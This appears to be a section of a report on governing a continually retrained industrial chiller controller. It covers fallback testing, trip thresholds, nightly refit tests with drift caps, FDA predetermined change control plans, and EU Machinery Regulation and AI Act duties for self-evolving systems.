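The better the learned policy, the less often the fallback is used. Running the fallback on a schedule, as Trane's plants did every second day, shows only that it still works from the conditions present at those times. Heydari Shahna and colleagues' fallback reached the goal in all 20 simulations when it ran alone, but they warn that this does not establish that it can recover from the states a learned policy leaves behind.

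Engineers can take the states with the smallest margins from the past year's action log, load them into a simulator and start the fallback from each one. They should repeat this whenever the policy has changed substantially, since a new version may bring the plant into states that the old one avoided.

Live handovers are also necessary because the simulator may be wrong. If the plant runs one a week and all 52 in a year succeed, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent. Software should choose the times at random, within limits that the operators accept, because a handover every Monday at eight would keep testing the same mild conditions.

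Technicians can test the monitor by feeding a recorded fault into its inputs and measuring how long the equipment takes to receive the fallback's first command, which a handover started by hand does not test. They should do the same with a sensor that stops reporting, because a missing value may not trigger a rule that only compares numbers with a limit. The fallback's rules also need updating after maintenance. If the plant replaces a pump and nobody updates them, the fallback may send commands to a machine that is no longer there.

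### When operators raise the threshold

False trips cost money and interrupt people's work. At 284 a year, the example plant's operators would deal with more than five a week, each of which hands control to a less efficient controller. Sooner or later somebody will propose a higher threshold. Raising it from 3σ to 4.4σ would remove nearly all the false trips, but the average time to detect a 1σ shift would rise from under four hours to 11 days, and operators would see no sign of this on the control-room screen.

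The operators are often right that the threshold is bad. The contract should give them a legitimate way to get it changed, and should require engineers to examine the metric before changing the threshold. Correcting for correlated errors or moving to a CUSUM alarm may remove the nuisance alarms without the long delay.

If the threshold does have to rise, the request should go to a named person who is responsible for safety and does not answer for production. Before approving it, that person should see the past year's log rerun with the proposed value and a list of the real faults that the plant would have caught later or missed. The change-control plan also needs to cap the total increase since the last approval, because five increases of 10 per cent each raise a threshold by 61 per cent. An operator who has to bypass a trip during a sensor fault should be able to do so at once, but the bypass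 should expire at the end of the shift and be recorded in the action log.

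## The FDA's predetermined change control plans

US medical-device law contains the most developed legal version of a change-control plan. Companies generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new AI device, and normally have to apply again if they later make a significant change. In December 2022 Congress created an exception in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again.

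The FDA explained what it expects for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued with the same three-part structure in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

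### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. Typical changes are retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting the same signal from another make of scanner, or tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. For each change, the company states whether people or software will install it, whether every device will get it, and how often to expect it. When the FDA first proposed the idea in 2019, Feng and colleagues expected companies to seek permission for as wide a range of changes as they could, so the preference for short lists restrains companies.

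The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test the changes. It covers four procedures:

- Data management: how the company collects new data and keeps the test data away from the people and software that train the model.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what starts a retraining, such as a set amount of new data, a detected drift or a date.
- Performance evaluation: the metrics, statistical tests and pass marks. The company compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, and if the software drives hardware, it tests the hardware too.
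- Update procedures: how a new version reaches users, what the company tells them, how it monitors the result and whether it can return to an earlier version.

If a new version fails its tests, the company records the failure and does not install it. It may repeat the tests only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It also describes how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. A company whose controller has 365 versions a year can't treat the combined effect as a formality, as a company that updates its device once a year might.

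One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, and may release the new version if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software catches, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

### What falls outside a plan

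In the same example, the retrained software is found to predict instability before it begins. Although this is an improvement, the maker has to apply again before claiming it, because the plan contained no tests for predicting a future state. Similarly, software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays cannot start looking for collapsed lungs under its existing plan, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

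A planned change also falls outside the plan if the company does not follow the protocol. In another example, a company retrains its software as planned but has to use a different method to decide which answers are correct, so it needs a new application. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, Congress also requires the new device to be compared with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Changes made under the plan therefore cannot become part of the standard for the next device until the FDA has reviewed the result.

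### Automatic updates and updates for one site

The FDA's guidance covers devices that install their own updates, which it equates with "continuous learning", and a plan may provide for anything from yearly to continuous updates. But the FDA promises only to consider such plans, weighing the device's benefits and risks, the particular changes and the agency's own experience. It suggests that companies set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates" but gives no numbers, and it recommends that they discuss their ideas with the agency before applying.

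A plan may also allow different versions of a device at different sites. The company has to explain which local conditions justify a local change, and the labelling has to reflect the version at each site. In the FDA's example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular disorder, and only the hospitals concerned get the new version. The controller in the example plant is an extreme case, because it learns from a single site and runs nowhere else. However, it moves the equipment itself, whereas a clinician enters the settings that the ventilator software recommends.

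### How companies use the plans

Few AI devices have a plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. The counts cover different sets of devices, and the public records are unreliable. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and the devices' own summaries disagreed for nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans that it examined.

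*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) describes two published plans. Clarius OB AI estimates a fetus's age and weight from ultrasound images. Its plan lets the maker change the network's architecture, training methods and output processing, and extend the software to newer versions of the company's scanners. SleepStageML identifies stages of sleep from recordings of brain activity. Its plan covers similar changes and also lets the company adjust the thresholds that decide whether a recording is good enough to analyse. A plant contract should leave out that last permission, because the supplier could use it to make the controller accept readings from a failing sensor.

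One company has reported in detail on using its plan. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe a single planned change, a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. They ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly cleared, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. Each gain is three patients, so the test does not establish an improvement. The plan required the new version to meet the original device's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity, and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original. The new version easily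 met the second requirement. When lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients, the software uses the original version.

A 10-point margin is generous for a device that catches 41 per cent of cases, since a true fall to 32 per cent would be within it. But comparing each update with the original prevents every later update from losing another 10 points.

None of these examples involves a device that updates itself in use, and no published plan appears to cover one. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, note that companies generally lock AI devices once they are on the market and validate any change before releasing it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an authorised plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The plans are therefore a tested way to approve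 occasional updates, but using them for daily updates is still an extrapolation.

### Criticisms and replies

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, assess a European Commission proposal to introduce similar plans for medical devices. (The EU's AI Act already exempts some changes a provider determines in advance.) They call the plans a positive development but object that a plan covers only changes a company can foresee when it applies, which leaves out the open-ended adaptation that many advanced systems are designed for.

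The objection is right, but it matters less for the example plant than for a medical product that may acquire new abilities. The plant's next update is known in advance, since it will refit its networks tomorrow on one more day of data, but nobody can foresee the resulting policy. The plan can therefore describe the refit exactly and set limits on the policy, much like the guardrails the FDA suggests for automatic updates.

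A second complaint, from Afdideh and colleagues, is that the guidance does not specify which metrics should trigger an update or a rollback, what thresholds to use, how to detect drift or what the audit trail should contain. The FDA could hardly set one threshold for both ultrasound software and ventilators, but anyone who copies its three headings into a plant contract still has to work out most of the details.

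The public can see little of what companies have promised. The radiology review scored each plan's published description out of 8, and the average was 5. No public summary described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain more, because the FDA lets companies leave trade secrets out of the summaries, but outsiders cannot check. A plant owner, however, can refuse to sign until the supplier shows the whole plan.

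Cost may explain part of the low uptake. Carvalho points out that a plan takes regulatory, technical and clinical expertise to write and continuous monitoring to maintain, which is hard on small firms. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained authorisation, and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Many companies may not expect to change their devices enough to need a plan. Use is growing in radiology, where 22 of the 34 devices with plans obtained clearance in 2025.

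### A plan for the example plant

The description of modifications for the example plant can be short.

| Change | Within the plan? | Condition or reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily refit with the same inputs, actions, reward and limits | Yes | The new version passes every test below |
| Return to an earlier version | Yes | Automatic after a trip |
| Replacement of a broken sensor with the same model | Yes | The fallback runs until a technician has calibrated the sensor and the policy has passed its tests again |
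| Tighter limit | Yes | A replay of the past year's log shows that the controller would always have had an allowed action |
| Looser limit | No | It widens the operating envelope |
| New actuator | No | The plant has no data on its effects, and the 59 constraints on actions do not mention it |
| New sensor that adds a measurement | No | The stored test conditions have no value for it |
| Changed reward | No | The policy would pursue a goal that nobody approved |
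| New network design or learning rule | No | The approval covers this learning procedure |

The FDA accepts some new inputs and network designs, so this list is stricter than some medical plans. A person installs those medical changes after weeks or months of testing, whereas software would install changes at the plant overnight.

The modification protocol then becomes a nightly routine:

1. Software closes the day's records and refits the ten networks. It leaves out one day in seven, which a random draw selected in advance, and adds those days to a test set that the learner can never read. It has to hold out whole days, because a reading taken at 14:05 is nearly a copy of the one at 14:00.
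2. It compares the new networks' forecasts with the measurements on the held-out days, about 15,000 decisions after a year. The errors may not exceed those of the approved version by more than an agreed margin.
3. It runs the new version through 500 simulated days and accepts at most nine failures, the limit worked out earlier for daily releases.
4. It gives the new version 500 stored plant conditions, the reference states, and compares its 12 settings with those of yesterday's version and those of the approved version.
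5. If the new version passes everything, it takes control and the control-room screen shows its number. If it fails anything, yesterday's version stays and the software records why.

An owner who cannot spare 100 machines for the simulated days could still refit daily but release only one version a week, which would need about 15 machines.

The plan should forbid a second attempt with different random starting weights on the same night after a failed test. If a bad version has a 10 per cent chance of passing, five attempts raise the chance that one gets through to 41 per cent. The plan should copy the FDA's rule on repeated tests and allow a retest only after an engineer shows that the failure came from something other than the new version, such as a crashed simulator.

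Repeated use also makes the held-out days a less reliable test. The learner cannot read them, but an engineer who sees 200 nightly scores and then adjusts the learning rule has learned from them indirectly. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. At the example plant, a change to the learning rule already requires re-certification, and the assessors should use days that the engineers have never scored.

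A further check can compare the day's measurements with those in the approval records, but one day of data is too little. Afdideh and colleagues tested a drift score on patients from two hospitals. The score crossed its threshold for minor drift in 11 per cent of the batches from the other hospital when each batch had 200 patients, and in all of them when each had 500. It never reached the higher threshold for an alarm. The example plant records 288 sets of readings a day, and successive readings resemble each other far more than patients do. A check on several weeks of data would be more dependable.

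Automatic rollback needs two steps. A trip first gives control to the fallback controller, which keeps the plant running. Software can then restore an earlier learned version. If a new version fails suddenly on its first morning, yesterday's version is a sensible choice. If performance has deteriorated slowly, yesterday's version will be nearly as bad as today's, so the plant should return to the approved version instead. The approved version must first pass the current tests, because the equipment may have changed since approval.

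### Why a limit on each update is not enough

Suppose the plan allows each nightly refit to change a setting by at most 2 per cent on the reference states. A faulty sensor makes the cooling-tower fans look more effective than they are, and every refit raises their speed by the full 2 per cent, which the plan allows. After 30 nights the fans run 1.02³⁰ = 1.81 times as fast as in the approved version. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so they would use almost six times as much electricity.

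The plan therefore also needs a cap on total change from the approved version. The table shows the effect of a 10 per cent cap on fans that start at half speed.

| Refits since approval | Speed with the 2% limit only | Speed with a 10% cap as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| 5 | 55.2% | 54.1%, refit refused |
| 10 | 60.9% | 54.1% |
| 30 | 90.6% | 54.1% |

On the fifth night the cap blocks the new version, and an engineer has to find out why the refits keep moving toward faster fans. If scale has built up in a heat exchanger, faster fans could be the right response, and the blocked refit alerts the owner that the exchanger needs cleaning.

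Only re-certification should move the baseline. If it moved automatically every month, the 10 per cent cap would allow the speed to reach 3.1 times the original within a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). Congress applied the same principle when it required comparisons between devices to use the version that the FDA had authorised.

An average over the reference states can hide a dangerous change. If a new version doubled the fan speed in 10 of the 500 states and left the rest alone, the average change would be 2 per cent. The plan needs a limit for each state as well as for the average. It also needs a separate count for on/off commands, such as the number of states in which the new version starts a different chiller.

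The limits should reflect the ordinary variation between refits. Engineers can measure this before approval by refitting the networks 20 times on identical data with different random starting weights. If the settings typically differ by 3 per cent, a 2 per cent nightly limit will block healthy versions most nights. The plan should also require each refit to start from fresh weights, so that random differences from one night's training don't carry over to the next. If training continues from yesterday's weights, these differences can accumulate. A setting that moved up or down at random by 2 per cent of its approved value each night would reach the 10 per cent cap after about 25 nights on average, even with nothing wrong at the plant.

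Performance losses also need a limit. Feng and colleagues considered a rule that compares every update only with the first approved version. This prevents performance from falling below that version's, but it lets a much-improved model lose all its gains. Comparing only with the latest version encourages improvement but permits bio-creep, the slow decline seen in their simulations. The FDA's advice to compare updates with both versions therefore makes sense.

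Afdideh and colleagues built software that checks each retrained model against a fixed minimum and against the original model. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data engineered to exercise each rule. The original model caught 72.3 per cent of cases. The software rejected any version that caught less than 65 per cent and normally sent any version more than 1.5 points below the original to clinicians for review. One retrained version caught 70.2 per cent, which passed the fixed minimum, but the software flagged it because it was 2.1 points below the original.

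The next version caught only 69.7 per cent, but the software approved it because its alarm for unusual incoming data had gone off, and the design ignores the comparison when that happens. Afdideh and colleagues reason that a risk to the model in service strengthens the case for replacing it. A plant with a working fallback controller can switch to it while engineers examine both versions, so that reasoning does not apply there. A plant's plan should never let an alarm relax a release test.

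In a second trial, on brain-tumour scans, a new version had to score at least as well as the last released one. That rule prevents any decline, but after the score reached 0.742 at the seventh update, the software rejected all five later versions, including one at 0.707, although it had earlier released one at 0.690. If the best score was partly luck, every later version would have to match a lucky score. On the example plant, a small fixed tolerance around the approved version's performance would avoid this.

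### Where the medical model does not fit

A medical test set consists of separate patients, and the FDA generally expects it to come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. The example plant has one site and no population to sample. A hundred summer days at one building provide little evidence about a pump failure in winter, and another building's data would come from different equipment. Simulation has to supply the missing evidence, so the plan depends on the simulator far more than a medical plan does.

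Feng and colleagues analyzed only software that informs a clinician, not software that prescribes treatment. The exclusion matters here because a controller chooses actions, as prescribing software does. Developers can test a new diagnostic model on last year's scans because its answers do not alter them. The plant's log, like the records at Yokkaichi, holds only the results of actions already taken, so the held-out days can test the networks' forecasts but not the new policy's choices.

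An industrial plant has some advantages over a medical device. A meter shows within minutes how much energy an action used, while confirming a lung diagnosis may take surgery and months of follow-up. The fallback controller can replace a bad version at once, and interlocks block many dangerous commands whichever version is running.

The FDA's authority is the hardest part to reproduce. The agency reviews the plan before the product goes on sale and can act against a company that departs from it. An industrial plant may answer to a workplace-safety authority, an environmental agency, a building inspector and an insurer, but none of them necessarily reviews the controller's learning rule. Many process plants review alterations through an internal procedure called management of change, but the people who run it work for the company that wants the energy savings. An owner could give the FDA's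 role to an outside assessor, who would hold a signed copy of the plan and the approved version's checksum. The contract would require the assessor's agreement before anyone changed the baseline.

Responsibility is also more divided at the example plant than it is for a medical device, which one manufacturer designs, retrains and is responsible for. The plant's supplier controls the learning software, while its owner replaces pumps, calibrates sensors and decides which rooms need cooling. Either can make a change that invalidates the tests without telling the other. Both should sign the plan, and each should have the right to suspend refits without the other's consent.

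## European law on machines that change their own behaviour

Two European Union laws can apply to an industrial controller that keeps learning after sale. The Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, including chillers, pumps and fans. The AI Act covers AI systems in general, and most of its duties concern those it classes as high-risk. Legislators amended both laws in July 2026. They postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 or August 2027 to December 2027 or August 2028. The AI Act also now leaves most of the rules on AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation.

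### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must show that a new machine meets the regulation's essential health and safety requirements before selling it or putting it into service. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer. Machines that lawfully reached the market before that date may stay on the market.

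The regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour" instead of AI and does not define the phrase. Its preamble describes machines that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards it can foresee from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour over the machine's life. The supplier of the example plant would therefore have to consider before the sale what a year of nightly refits might do, such as speeding up the fans by 2 per cent a night.

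Annex III, which lists the safety requirements, sets three duties for control systems with self-evolving behaviour:

- The controller must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

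A line on the floor can mark a mobile robot's movement space, but nothing in a chiller plant moves around, so the defined task matters more there. The operating envelope is the natural way to define that task. The duty does not allow occasional failures, whereas the deployment contract that Jang and colleagues propose accepts failure in 5 per cent of conditions. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a statistical test alone and needs hard limits outside the policy, like the 59 action constraints on the example plant. If the state of the art cannot meet a requirement, the regulation allows the machine to fall short, but it must come as close as possible.

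Annex III also prohibits, including during the learning phase, any change to settings or rules by the machine or an operator that could lead to a hazardous situation. AutoSafe, the blending method that learns how late its fallback steps in, would be acceptable only if every value it can learn is safe.

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it plans to do and why. Such explanations would have helped at Yokkaichi, where the policy's unfamiliar valve movements made operators nervous. The example plant's screen could show the chosen setpoints, the forecast power and the limit that ruled out the next-cheapest option.

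### Independent assessment of learned safety functions

Most manufacturers assess their own machines, but a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must always assess the products listed in Part A of the regulation's Annex I. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with built-in systems that behave this way, but the notified body assesses only those systems.

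The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body examines a design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it. In unit verification, the body examines one machine. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing the product.

A safety function that retrains every night fits type-examination poorly, because by the second day the function differs from the version the notified body examined. Full quality assurance comes closest to approving a learning procedure, which the FAA thinks assurance of learning AI must address. The notified body would still have to judge whether the manufacturer's nightly tests could catch a bad version.

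Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer that needs a new examination because of the AI requirements can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

A safety function that learns in service is self-evolving under any interpretation. The dispute is over whether the term also covers models that a manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale. Most learned components are sold this way.

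Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the phrase covers frozen models, explicitly including frozen reinforcement-learning policies, because a trained model is hard to predict regardless of when it was trained. Intertek sells this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in the answer. Murphy (2026), an in-house lawyer at the automation company Pilz, also reads the phrase as covering AI-based safety systems in general in *Machine head*.

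The law's history partly supports them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) listed two separate worries, that software updates change a machine's behaviour after sale and that manufacturers may be unable to fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. The second worry also applies to frozen models, as do two of the criteria for adding products to Part A (a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in risk assessment methods).

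The wording supports the narrower reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches", which follows it. The rule on risk assessment also refers to behaviour that evolves during the machine's life, whereas a frozen network without memory always gives the same output for the same input.

The narrower reading seems more faithful to the text, but a maker of frozen safety functions would still be wise to use a notified body. An unnecessary assessment wastes time and money, but if the maker assesses itself and the Court of Justice later adopts the broader reading, it will have sold machines without a mandatory check. The Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four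 chapters on 5 November 2026. The drafters had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions.

The dispute matters less for the Yokkaichi policy, which performs no safety function and so would not need a notified body on either reading. Settling it would only decide whether duties such as staying within a defined task apply to such a policy.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

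Someone who makes a substantial modification to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and must assess it again. If the change affects only one machine in an assembly, the duty covers only that machine. Murphy warns that on a complex line several companies may each become responsible for their own part.

A change must meet all of these conditions to be substantial:

1. It happens after sale or first use, by physical or digital means.
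2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that the existing safety control system must be altered to handle, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a retrained policy makes a packing robot's arm swing faster. The change is substantial if the owner has to add a light curtain and reprogram the safety controller to read it, but not if the existing fence still protects everyone, even though the risk has risen. A retrained chiller policy will rarely require a new guard, so a plant that re-certified only when a change met the legal definition would almost never re-certify. Its change-control plan therefore needs stricter triggers, such as the 10 per cent cap on drift from the approved version.

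The second condition gives suppliers a reason to describe planned changes broadly. If a manual states that the controller "may improve itself", every later change might count as planned. But the supplier must then include the foreseeable hazards of those changes in its risk assessment, so vague wording makes it responsible for more hazards.

### When the AI Act treats a controller as high-risk

An industrial controller can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can be a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, which the Act defines as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under one of the EU product laws the Act lists.

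*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's dates and its definition of a safety component. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks these amendments in the text of the Act.

| Type of controller | Example | When the high-risk duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety component of critical infrastructure | a learned shut-off in a district-heating network | 2 December 2027 |
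| Safety component of another listed product | a learned protection system on a pressure vessel | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | a learned stop function on a press | by 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

Under the new definition, a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation are not safety components. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, regardless of its purpose.

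Cooling is not on the list of critical infrastructure, so a chiller plant for offices falls outside the first route. A plant that cools a large data centre might count as part of critical digital infrastructure, but its controller would still have to be a safety component to fall within that route.

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety standards body KAN, describes this change as late and long contested. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules, such as those on risk management, logging and human oversight. From 20 January 2027 until those additions apply, which may be as late as August 2028, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour apply alone.

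The two routes can overlap, for instance when a learned safety function in a pump also protects a town's water supply. The omnibus specifies which assessment procedure applies to such overlaps for most other listed products, but not for machinery. A machinery supplier facing this overlap should ask its national authority before choosing a procedure.

### Logs, stopping and feedback loops

A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life. The Act does not list the fields that an industrial controller must log, but the records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the company that uses it) to monitor the system. An adaptive controller can hardly meet this requirement unless its log identifies the policy version used for each decision. The version register would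 also have to show how much each version differs from the approved one.

The two laws set different minimum periods for keeping records.

| Record | Minimum period | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | 6 months | AI Act |
| Data on the decisions of a self-evolving safety system | 1 year after collection | Machinery Regulation |
| Log of interventions and of safety-software versions | 5 years after each upload | Machinery Regulation |
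| Technical documentation | 10 years after sale or first use | both |

The Machinery Regulation's retention periods, one year for data on safety decisions and five years for the log of safety software versions, are too short for an adaptive plant. If an inspector looks into an injury that happened 18 months ago, the log shows which version was running, but the manufacturer may already have deleted the data on that version's decisions, so nobody can replay them. The example plant's full action log takes up about 130 MB a year, or 1.3 GB over ten years, so a contract can require the plant to keep it for as long as the technical documentation at almost no cost. The contract should also give the plant's assessor and insurer access, because the Regulation requires the one-year and five-year records only so that manufacturers can prove conformity to a national authority.

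People must be able to oversee a high-risk system while it runs. They must be able to ignore or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement applies to the AI system, not necessarily to the machinery around it, so returning control of the example plant to its old rules should be enough. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A plant where operators feel they have to phone for permission, as some did at Yokkaichi, would have trouble showing that they have that authority.

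The Act is less strict about automatic protection. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but it doesn't require a fallback controller or a trip threshold. The X-15 crash showed that a person may be too slow to intervene, so a governance contract for a fast process needs an automatic trip even though the law requires only a manual stop.

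The Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. The example plant has this risk. If the policy wrongly avoids a chiller, the next night's data contain few records of that chiller running, so the refit has little evidence to correct the mistake. Exploration within the approved limits would supply some of the missing data, as would the days when the plant runs on the old rules.

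### Changes determined in advance

The AI Act defines a substantial modification much more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. The definition covers any change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A change can qualify even if it does not require a new guard. After such a change, the system needs a new conformity assessment.

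Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical means that will keep the system compliant.

This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the oversight is weaker. The provider of a safety component for critical infrastructure assesses its own system without a notified body, so nobody outside the company has to see the plan before the controller enters service. A plant owner can fill this gap by making an independent review of the plan a condition of purchase.

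The article does not specify how precisely a provider must determine a change. For daily learning, it seems reasonable to accept a fixed retraining procedure with fixed limits on its results, as in the example plant's change-control plan. Because the article also covers changes in performance, the provider should state the range it expects, such as that plan's limits on simulated failures and total drift. A version that exceeded those limits would fall outside the exception.

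The exception in Article 43(4) of the AI Act may not carry over to machinery, because the omnibus does not list that article among the provisions the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. A machine builder can instead rely on the condition that a change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. This protects planned refits in a similar way, but does not explicitly require documentation of how the system will stay compliant.

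When a high-risk system enters service before the relevant start date, the Act's requirements generally apply to it only after a significant change in its design. It is unclear whether a year of automatic refits could count as such a change. A supplier that installs an adaptive controller in 2027 should therefore record the original design and its permitted changes, even though no conformity assessment is due yet.

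### The state of the standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. These standards are largely missing for learned components in machinery.

The Commission's request for standards under the Machinery Regulation, adopted in January 2025, covers AI-powered safety features. Yet according to the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the standards bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. A year later, the Commission's reviewers had nearly finished checking around 670 existing machinery standards against the new regulation, and the Commission expected to restrict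 some of them where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. Following an old standard in full may therefore leave the learned part of a machine uncovered.

Under the omnibus, compliance with the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act creates the same presumption until machinery standards on AI exist. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the essential requirements apply in full even without machinery standards on AI. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* predicts a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery.

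A safety function that learns in service would need assessment by a notified body even if a complete set of standards existed, because Part A of Annex I does not allow self-assessment. Standards would make the assessment more predictable. Without them, manufacturers and notified bodies have to agree case by case on what counts as enough evidence.

### A learned optimiser above intact interlocks

In the example plant, the learned policy chooses setpoints to save energy, while the interlocks and the building management system's checks stay as they were. Under the AI Act, this policy would normally not be a safety component, but it could count as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act doesn't specify whether to assess that danger with the interlocks working.

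It makes sense to assume that the interlocks work, since a bad command endangers nobody if an interlock blocks it. The classification then depends on whether the interlocks cover every dangerous action the policy can take, including combinations that never occurred under the old rules. The supplier should test this by simulating the most extreme actions the constraints permit, with the interlocks active, and keep the results as evidence for its classification.

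Adding the optimiser to an existing plant is not a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation if it requires no new protective measures. In a new machine, the manufacturer is responsible for the whole control system, including keeping it within its defined task. If the machine is not on the Annex I list, the manufacturer can assess it without a notified body. The owner remains responsible for maintaining the interlocks. Neither law requires an action log, a trip threshold or a limit on drift for this optimiser, so the governance contract must include them.

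### A learned safety function

Suppose a machine builder replaces a compressor's fixed vibration limit with a neural network that stops the compressor when it detects a dangerous fault. The builder is the manufacturer. It needs a notified body if the network learns in service or, on the broader reading, even if the network doesn't. If another company sells the network separately as a safety component, that company is responsible for the component and the builder for the complete machine.

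The builder should freeze the network between assessments. Nightly learning would help little because dangerous faults are rare. If one occurs every ten years, about 3,650 nightly updates would add only one example. Each update could also make the network less sensitive to the fault, and the operators would probably find out only when it failed to stop the compressor.

A network that instead protected the compressor's pressure vessel would come under the law on pressure equipment. Pressure equipment stays on the list of products to which the AI Act applies directly, so from August 2028 the supplier might have to meet the Act's own requirements. A chiller contains both moving parts and refrigerant under pressure, so its supplier may have to sort its learned safety functions by the hazard each one controls.

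### An operator that retrains a purchased controller

An owner who buys a frozen controller and starts refitting it every night on the plant's own data may take over some of the supplier's legal duties. If the supplier planned for and documented this refitting, it remains responsible for refits within the documented limits, and the owner must follow its instructions. An owner's change-control plan does not give the same protection under the AI Act, because Article 43(4) covers only changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment. The owner should therefore ask the supplier to add the retraining procedure to its technical file before the sale.

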